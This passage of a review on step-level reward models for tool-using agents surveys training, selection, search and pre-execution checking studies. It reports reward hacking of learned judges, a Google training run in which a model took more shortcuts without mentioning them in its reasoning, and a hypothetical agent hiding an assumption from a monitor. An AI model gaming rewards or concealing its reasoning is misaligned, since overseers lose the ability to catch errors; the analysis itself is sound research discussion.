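Step scores are most useful when a run fails. In a pilot analysis, Li and colleagues went back one step in failed runs and found that 95% still could not be recovered. When they went back four steps, 76% still could not. Some of those tasks may have been too hard for the agent from any starting point, but in many cases the trouble probably began well before the end, and a penalty for the final result gives little guidance about those earlier steps. The Agents-A1 Team (2026), which describes a 35-billion-parameter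 agent in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, keeps failed runs in its training records for a related reason. The records link each action to its evidence and result, and to a check on the step where one applies, so that developers can assign credit across steps.

A cautious developer could use step scores only in failed runs. When a run succeeds, the outcome already shows that its steps were good enough, and a mistaken judge could only discourage a working solution. Even an imperfect judge may help when every run in a group fails, because the outcome doesn't distinguish between the runs. But runs that succeed by luck would still get full credit for their bad steps, and the PRO-Step experiments suggest that such runs are common.

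### Fewer flawed steps in multi-step search

Kim and colleagues trained their search agent differently from the others, using tree search and direct preference optimisation (DPO). At each point in a run, the agent tries three possible next steps, and the tree search explores what follows. A step's value is the average success of the runs that continue from it, plus 0.3 if a judge with 8 billion parameters approves the step. DPO then raises the probability of the higher-valued step relative to the lower-valued one. The trained agent runs without the judge.

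Across five question sets, the agent gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time on average. A version trained from the same search trees without the judge's approval reached 32.7%. The gain is not very robust, since raising the weight of the judge's approval from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 31.4%, which is worse than ignoring the judge.

Kim and colleagues looked for flawed steps in runs that ended with the right answer. Without the judge in training, 447 of 1,500 questions were answered correctly, and 40.3% of those correct runs contained a flawed intermediate step. With the judge, 474 were answered correctly, and 26.8% of those runs contained one. By these figures, the number of correct runs with no flawed step rose from about 267 to about 347.

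This is some of the best evidence that a learned step reward can lead to fewer wrong steps, because the two versions differed only in how they selected training pairs. But the model that marked the flawed steps also labelled the judge's training data, so the agent may partly have learned that model's preferences. The count also covers only correct runs. In a correct run with a flawed step, the agent may have repaired its mistake, so a lower rate could reflect fewer repairs as well as fewer errors.

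Kim and colleagues also conclude that their agent recovers better from failed searches than Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes alone. They compared runs in which the first search missed the key passage and a later search found it. The table shows their figures for the largest set of multi-step questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the last row calculated by subtraction from the set's 12,576 questions.

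| When the agent found the key passage | Search-R1: questions | Search-R1: correct | PRO-Step: questions | PRO-Step: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 4,302 | 42.5% | 4,732 | 54.6% |
| In a later search | 4,002 | 47.4% | 2,945 | 52.8% |
| Never | 4,272 | about 16% | 4,899 | about 29% |

PRO-Step recovered from failed searches less often than Search-R1. When the first search missed the key passage, PRO-Step later found it about 38% of the time, compared with about 48% for Search-R1. PRO-Step still scored higher overall because its first searches were better, it made better use of the passage when it found it, and it correctly answered many questions without ever finding it. Some of those answers may have come from other passages or from guessing.

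One of the paper's examples does show an error spreading. ReasonRAG, another search agent, had to identify a television network to find a date. It settled on NBC instead of CBS, repeated the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. PRO-Step moved on from NBC to CBS and found the date.

### When a judge's advice makes training worse

Kim and colleagues had their judge write an explanation before each score, and they tried to use these explanations to create examples of recovery from errors. They took 1,456 questions that the agent had failed, added the judge's criticism to the prompt, and had the original model continue from the last good step. They added the new runs to the training data.

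The agent's accuracy on test questions fell from 34.5% to 23.8%, even though training seemed to go better. The loss fell by about half compared with the earlier data, and the agent preferred the right step in 91% of pairs instead of 81%. The new runs contained long comments on criticism that the agent would not receive in normal use, so it had learned to continue from prompts that would never occur. Checking final answers could not detect the problem because many of the new answers were correct.

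Wang and colleagues use a judge's advice more successfully in OpenClaw-RL. When a tool result shows what the agent should have done, the judge turns it into a short hint. The agent's model uses the hint to recalculate the probability of each word in its original response, and the agent trains towards those probabilities. Training became unstable when hints were chosen at random. It improved when the software chose the hint that changed the model's likely next words the least, and limited how far the probability of any one word could shift. A judge's advice seems to help most when the corrected behaviour is close to what the agent might have done anyway.

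### Side-by-side comparisons

Most of these studies compare one new method with outcome-only training. Li and colleagues compared five earlier methods that use step-level or other detailed rewards, on the same three sets of tool tasks. The table shows average success rates for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The ReAct row shows the result of prompting alone, without reinforcement learning.

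| Method | Main source of reward | Toolathlon | TOUCAN | TRAJECT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 24.1% | 33.5% | 27.3% |
| ToolRL | Match with reference calls | 21.4% | 21.9% | 36.5% |
| StepTool | Success and contribution of each call | 27.5% | 21.4% | 30.8% |
| IPR | Continued runs | 21.2% | 21.3% | 40.7% |
| AWPO | Judged quality of reasoning | 24.2% | 27.3% | 28.9% |
| AgentPRM | Learned estimate of progress | 24.6% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
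| Li and colleagues' method | Learned comparison of possible calls | 46.4% | 50.7% | 52.0% |

On TOUCAN, where the agent must choose from a very large collection of tools, all five earlier methods did worse than ReAct. ReAct also scored slightly higher than each of them on average across all three sets. Researchers may not tune other people's methods as carefully as their own, and the success labels came from GPT-4o. Even so, the results suggest that gains from step rewards in one setting often don't carry over to another.

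Li and colleagues' method also uses the learned scores to choose each call after training, so its results don't isolate the effect of step rewards either. Removing the step reward from training lowered average success by about five points, from 49.7% to 44.4%. Much of the scorer's value came from simulated data, without which success fell to 38.6%. The simulator gives every tool roughly the same average chance of success, but gives a higher value to pairs of tools that often follow each other in past runs. The scorer therefore learns mainly to prefer common sequences, which may not help with an unusual request.

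Step rewards also lowered scores in some of Ma and colleagues' experiments. Their 3-billion-parameter search agent scored 32.75% with outcome-only PPO, 31.86% with a version of AgentPRM that labels calls by whether they can lead to a correct answer, and 30.66% with StepSearch, which rewards searches for relevance and new information. These rewards probably did not separate good runs from bad ones well enough.

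The training algorithm often matters more than the step rewards. For the same search agent without call scores, switching from PPO to GRPO raised accuracy by 9.6 points, while adding the scores raised it by 2.2 points with PPO and 1.2 with GRPO. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) found that rewards for each turn speed up training, but that performance and stability depend heavily on the algorithm. Step rewards that improve on a weak baseline may therefore add nothing to a stronger one.

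### Why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and decided against them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a learned judge leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

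Tool use largely removes the first problem, because each call and its result form a natural step. It also helps with the second, because the result gives the judge evidence that a line of pure reasoning does not. Labels that are right 80% to 90% of the time have been good enough for modest gains. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the labels for the Tool-call Reward Model.

Reward hacking remains a problem, although researchers have found ways to limit it. Ma and colleagues corrected the incentive to make fewer calls, and iStar keeps retraining its scorer on the agent's latest runs. The Tool-call Reward Model also adds only 8.8% to the time for each training step. But these comparisons all used agents with no more than 8 billion parameters, so they don't address DeepSeek's objection about large-scale training, where an agent has far more opportunity to find and exploit a judge's mistakes.

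A more recent case from Google shows how a penalty can hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

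The same thing could happen with a judge that reads an agent's reasoning as well as its tool calls. Suppose the agent writes, "I don't know which month the flight is in, so I'll assume next month." Penalising this step might teach the agent to check the date, or to make the same assumption without writing it down. In the second case, the wrong booking call would be just as likely, and a monitor would find it harder to catch the error before it spread.

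## Using step scores to choose among runs or stop a bad one

Developers can also use step scores after training, when the agent is in use. Best-of-N selection uses them to choose among finished runs. In *step-level search*, the agent proposes several next steps, a scorer rates them, and the agent continues only from the highest-scoring ones.

### Better answers from the same runs

Suppose an agent has a 36% chance of completing a task and makes eight independent attempts. The chance that all eight fail is 0.64⁸, or about 3%, so a perfect selector would return a correct answer about 97% of the time. This would hide failed runs from the user, but each run would still have a 64% chance of failing, and errors would spread through it as before.

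Real selectors make mistakes, which limits how much extra runs can help. Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct runs and 20% of wrong ones, and the software picks at random from the approved runs. With eight runs, the answer is right about 68% of the time. A hundred runs would raise that only to 69%, because 31% of approved runs are wrong no matter how many runs there are.

Attempts at the same task are not independent. If an agent always solves the same 36% of its tasks and never solves the rest, eight attempts are no better than one. Real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

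### How ToolComp turns step scores into a choice

In January 2025, Nath and colleagues published an early direct comparison of a PRM with an ORM for choosing among tool-use runs. Both scorers were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on data from runs that GPT-4o had corrected step by step. An agent attempted each of ToolComp's 485 questions 50 times, and each scorer repeatedly picked one run from a random 30. When the agent was the original Llama model, the PRM picked a correct run 42.65% of the time and the ORM 23.89%. When the agent was a version fine-tuned on corrected runs, the PRM reached 60.25% and the ORM about 49%, based on the reported gap of 11 points.

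The researchers needed a rule for turning the PRM's step scores into one score per run. They tried four on the fine-tuned agent's runs.

| Score for the whole run | Correct run chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average step score | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product of the step scores | 23.06% |

The PRM beats the ORM only under the first rule. Under the other three, it picks a correct run about half as often as the ORM does. This matters for cascades because a wrong step cannot lower a run's highest score. The invented scores below show what can happen in the flight example.

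| Run | Step scores | Highest | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up Oslo, reports Oslo's weather | 0.2, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Looks up Lisbon, reports Lisbon's weather | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Looks up Oslo, notices, looks up Lisbon, reports its weather | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

Choosing by the highest step score selects the Oslo run, even though the PRM gave its bad booking call a low score. Choosing by the lowest score rejects that run, but also rejects the one that repaired its mistake. The product ranks the repaired run last because its extra step multiplies the total by another number below 1. Nath and colleagues noticed similar problems in their scored runs, where the lowest and average scores penalised agents that had recovered and the product favoured short runs.

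In the runs that the PRM selected, the highest-scoring step tended to come late. A good late step often means that the agent is close to a correct answer, so the PRM seems to have worked mainly by identifying runs with promising endings. Its success is therefore not evidence that it detected early errors.

The training data may partly explain this. Whenever GPT-4o corrected a step, the run continued from the corrected version, so the PRM was never trained on steps that followed an uncorrected error. The ORM was trained to prefer the fully corrected run to the original if GPT-4o had changed any step, even if the original's final answer was right. An ORM trained on right and wrong final answers might have performed better. The researchers also seem to have picked the best rule using the same questions on which they report the result, which would make the PRM look somewhat better than it is.

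The PRM's lead was largest on questions that needed nine to twelve steps, but there were only 62 of these. The larger lead could mean that step scores help most when an error can affect many later steps, or that the ORM scored long runs less accurately.

### Finding the first error

AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues' collection of human-labelled runs, tests more directly whether a judge can catch early errors. It contains 1,000 runs by five models, with a label on each of the 8,509 steps. Pairs of labellers agreed on 89.1% of steps. The labellers had seen suggestions from three language models, but a separate group that relabelled 100 runs without suggestions matched 84% of the original labels.

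Twenty models judged the same runs. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, close to the agreement between people. But it located the first error correctly in only 65.8% of runs. Under the error-propagation rule, many steps after an early mistake also count as wrong, and a judge can label most of those correctly without locating the first error.

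Even 65.8% probably overstates how well the judge finds errors. The score includes error-free runs, which count as successes if the judge finds no errors, and the two judges that the researchers examined closely often accepted wrong or neutral steps as good. Their accuracy on runs that did contain an error was therefore probably lower. But people also disagree about where a run went wrong, so some of the misses may be defensible.

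On two sets of search questions, the labellers marked 12% to 14% of the steps as wrong even in successful runs. A selector that rejects every run with a bad step would therefore discard many correct answers, which fits the poor results in ToolComp from judging runs by their lowest step score.

Fan and colleagues then used five of the judges to choose among eight runs on questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks for agents with web tools. The first rule in the table keeps the first run that the judge marks as successful. The second keeps the run with the largest share of good steps, and the third uses that share to choose among the runs marked as successful.

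| Judge | Predicted outcome | Share of good steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding step labels to the predicted outcome improved the choice of run for all five judges. However, the rule that uses only the outcome takes the first run that passes, so almost any sensible way of breaking ties might have helped. A comparison with a judge that gave a confidence score for each outcome would have been fairer.

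Taking the most common answer among the eight runs, which needs no judge, gave 49.1%. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking and Gemini clearly beat that. Picking a correct run whenever there was one would have given 77.4%, so even the best judge missed many correct answers. The percentages all match whole numbers of questions out of 53, so a difference of about two points is one question.

### Whether a judge should carry errors forward

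The same experiment compared marking each step on its own input with marking every step that depends on an error as wrong. With long runs, this choice can determine which run scores highest. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of 10, never repairs it, and handles every later step sensibly. If all the later steps depend on the mistake, a judge that marks each step on its own input would count 90% of the steps as good, while one that carries the error forward would count only 10%.

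| Judge | Errors carried forward | Each step marked separately |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |

Carrying errors forward helped the two stronger judges and hurt the weaker one, probably because the rule magnifies the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's. If a judge wrongly marks step 2 of a good run as an error, it may then reject the next eight steps and discard a correct answer.

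The evidence is thin, though, because there were only 53 questions. The gains amount to seven and three questions, and the weaker judge's loss is two, which could easily be chance. Still, the gain for DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking is among the better evidence that tracking how errors spread can improve selection, because only the marking rule changed.

### Learning to find errors from outcomes alone

A judge may not need human step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge reason about a run in writing, label each step, and then predict whether the run had succeeded. The judge earned a reward only if this prediction was right. Checking the steps should help the judge predict the outcome, so rewarding correct predictions should also encourage careful checking.

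It worked very well in mathematics. With 3,200 training examples, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on a standard score for locating errors in solutions. On AgentProcessBench, the same model correctly located the first error in 49.1% of runs, up from 43.7%. Two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points. The two tests use different measures, but the difference between the gains is too large for that to be the only reason.

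The September 2026 study offers a lower bound on how much the judge's written reasoning must reveal about the correctness of the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

H measures uncertainty in bits. D is whether the run succeeded, R is what the judge extracts from the run before it starts reasoning, and Y is the set of correct step labels. P_e is the judge's error rate in predicting the outcome, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty that this error rate leaves. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if someone knew which steps were right.

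For example, suppose success and failure seem equally likely before the judge reasons (1 bit of uncertainty), and the judge is wrong 10% of the time afterward (0.47 bits). If the step labels leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If they leave 0.5 bits, that minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

In mathematics, a wrong answer nearly always means that some step was wrong. But an agent can fail because it never ran a search it needed, even if nothing it did was clearly a mistake. It can also make a bad step, repair the error and succeed. The outcome of an agent's run is therefore weaker evidence about its individual steps, and a judge trained on outcomes learns less about where errors begin.

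Better error detection doesn't necessarily lead to much better selection either. When the Qwen3 model chose among eight mathematical solutions, training raised the accuracy of its choices only from 72.8% to 73.3%, while perfect selection would have reached 78.1%. The untrained model could already identify answers that were probably right, even though it was much worse at locating mistakes.

### Choosing the next call

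Step-level search needs a scorer that can compare possible next calls before the run is over. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 tests of this ability. Each test includes the history of a run, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The scorer has to pick the correct action, so random guessing would score 50%. In one test, the user wants to copy some files, but the copying tool works only inside the current folder, so the correct action is to change folder first and the wrong one is to copy the files immediately.

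Li and colleagues compared 17 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 73% and 75%. Four PRMs for mathematics or web browsing averaged between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing, so skill at judging steps in those areas did not carry over to tool use. The researchers' own 4-billion-parameter scorer, trained with GRPO, had the highest average, 78.6%.

That lead depends on one source of test cases. On cases from BFCL, a set of tool-calling tests, the trained scorer got 86.4%, while the three large models got between 41% and 46%. Only the scorer had trained on other BFCL cases. On the remaining three sources, the large models averaged 84% to 85% and the trained scorer 76%. GPT-5 and Claude also did worse than guessing on BFCL, which is strange because both had helped to check that the actions labeled correct were better. Some of the BFCL labels may be unreliable,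 or they may follow a pattern that a scorer can learn only from similar examples.

The test results seem to predict how much a scorer helps an agent. When Li and colleagues used different scorers to choose among eight candidates, the scorers with better test results generally produced larger gains. Scorers that got below 50% on the tests often made the agent perform worse than it did without them.

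### Searching step by step

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, trained a scorer for search. It estimates an agent's chance of success after each action, and its training loss for one step is:

½(M_t − Q_t)² + β[(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q_t − Q_{t−1})]²

M_t is the scorer's estimate of the chance of success after step t, Q_t is the target value for that estimate, and β is a weight, set at 1. The first part penalises errors in the estimate, and the second penalises errors in how much the scorer thinks the latest step changed the chance of success. For example, opening a login page takes an agent away from the page where it has to post a comment, but the scorer should count this as progress because the step is necessary.

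The search keeps a fixed number of partial runs, tries several next actions from each, scores all the results, and keeps only the best. The table shows success rates for a 3-billion-parameter agent on a simulated shopping website. Without search, the fine-tuned agent succeeded 46.0% of the time. The value model is a simpler scorer that learns to predict a run's final result from each of its steps.

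| Scorer | Keep 2, try 2 from each | Keep 4, try 4 from each | Keep 8, try 8 from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Value model | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

With the two simpler scorers, the widest search did worse than the middle one. The problem was clearer with a smaller agent, which succeeded on 30.5% of tasks without search but only 8.0% when an ORM guided the widest search. A wider search gives a scorer more chances to badly overrate an action. ORMs are especially prone to this because they learn from complete runs but have to rate partial ones.

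Search can stop some cascades in the surviving run because the software drops branches that start badly. The results are consistent with this, but Xi and colleagues measured only final scores. They also tested best-of-N and found that AgentPRM chose better than the other scorers. But each run's score in that test was the score of its last step, so the scorers were in effect rating how the run ended.

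*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach on nine kinds of task. It trained its scorer on shopping, household and science simulations. Choosing the best of five runs raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent from 52.7 to 61.5, and step-level search raised it to 63.3. With a judge of the same size that had not been trained to score, the average fell slightly, from 52.7 to 52.1.

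The gains on ordinary tools were smaller. On tasks that look up information, such as weather or films, the score rose from 76.1 to 82.1 with best-of-five and to 79.3 with search. On tasks that change something, such as a to-do list or a spreadsheet, best-of-five raised the score from 41.6 to 43.9, and search lowered it to 40.6. None of the scorer's training tasks involved tools like these.

### Stopping a bad run

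An agent could also stop a run when a step scores low. Stopping doesn't produce a correct answer, but it prevents further damage and saves computation for a new attempt. However, false alarms compound over a run, as errors do. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of good steps, and each flag ends the run, only 54% of correct 20-step runs finish. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% raises that to about 90%, but the judge will then miss more errors.

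None of these selection and search experiments tested early stopping on its own. Most of their judges could read how a run continued or compare it with other runs, which a live monitor can't do. The live monitor for Terminal-Bench missed most runs that were already beyond recovery.

### Checking a call before it runs

Choosing the best of several runs doesn't undo the actions taken in the others. If an agent makes eight attempts at booking a hotel with the real booking system, the user may end up with eight bookings. Step-level search has the same problem if the scorer needs to see each step's result, as in AgentRM. Both methods are safe only when the agent just looks things up, or when developers can give every run its own copy of the environment.

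The alternative is to check an action before it runs. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that write a program containing several tool calls. A language model reads the task and the tools' documentation, then writes a checklist for the program. The checklist covers whether the program uses the right tools, whether the arguments fit each tool's definition, whether values come from the task or an earlier result instead of being made up, and whether the output has the required form. The model then scores the program from 1 to 10 and explains each failure, and the agent revises the program. This repeats for up to five rounds, and only the best version runs.

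In one example, a program passes "-pool" as a preference to exclude hotels with a pool. The tool has no such option, but the call would still run without an error message. The checklist catches the problem, and the revised program requests hotels with a gym, then filters out those with a pool.

LeVine and colleagues tested the method with seven models on M3ToolEval, a set of tasks that combine several tools. The table shows average success rates.

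| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One program, no checks | 62% |
| Best of five programs, by the model's own rating | 62% |
| Best of five programs, by a checklist for the task | 69% |
| Run the program, then revise it using the result | 74% |
| Revise before running, using one general checklist | 78% |
| Revise before running, using a checklist for the task | 86% |

The same kind of checklist was much more useful for revising a program than for choosing among five. A revision can remove a misunderstanding that all five programs share, but choosing among them cannot. Checking a program before execution also worked better than revising it afterwards. LeVine and colleagues explain that the agent that revised afterwards retried only when it got an error message, and most of the faults didn't produce one.

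This comes closer to prevention than the other methods in this section, because the faulty program never runs. But the study measured success, not how many wrong calls the checks removed. The pattern across tasks gives the explanation some support. For the four OpenAI models, success rose by 41 to 48 percentage points on travel planning, where three calls depend on each other, and hardly changed on a trading task that passes little information between tools. There was also no clear gain on a separate set of mostly single calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 6 points on travel planning and 27 on the trading task. It already did well at travel planning without checks, which explains the small gain there but not the large gain on the trading task.

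The advantage also appeared when agents could act repeatedly. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the agent wrote and ran up to eight blocks of code per task. Checking every block before it ran gave a significantly higher success rate from the third block onwards. Extra turns narrowed the difference, since the unchecked agent could respond to visible errors, but its success rate remained lower.

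A check made before execution uses less information than one made afterwards. In ToolComp, hiding the tools' results from the PRM lowered its accuracy from 60.25% to 55.43%. In the flight example, a checklist could require the agent to look for the earliest future booking, but it could not show that the next flight is on Thursday.

The checks also depend on accurate documentation. When LeVine and colleagues cut off up to three-quarters of each tool's description, GPT-4o did worse overall but still gained about 20 points from the checklist. When they replaced the argument names with wrong ones, the checklist lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 60.0% to 42.1%, because the judge treated the wrong names as requirements and the agent rewrote correct calls to satisfy them.
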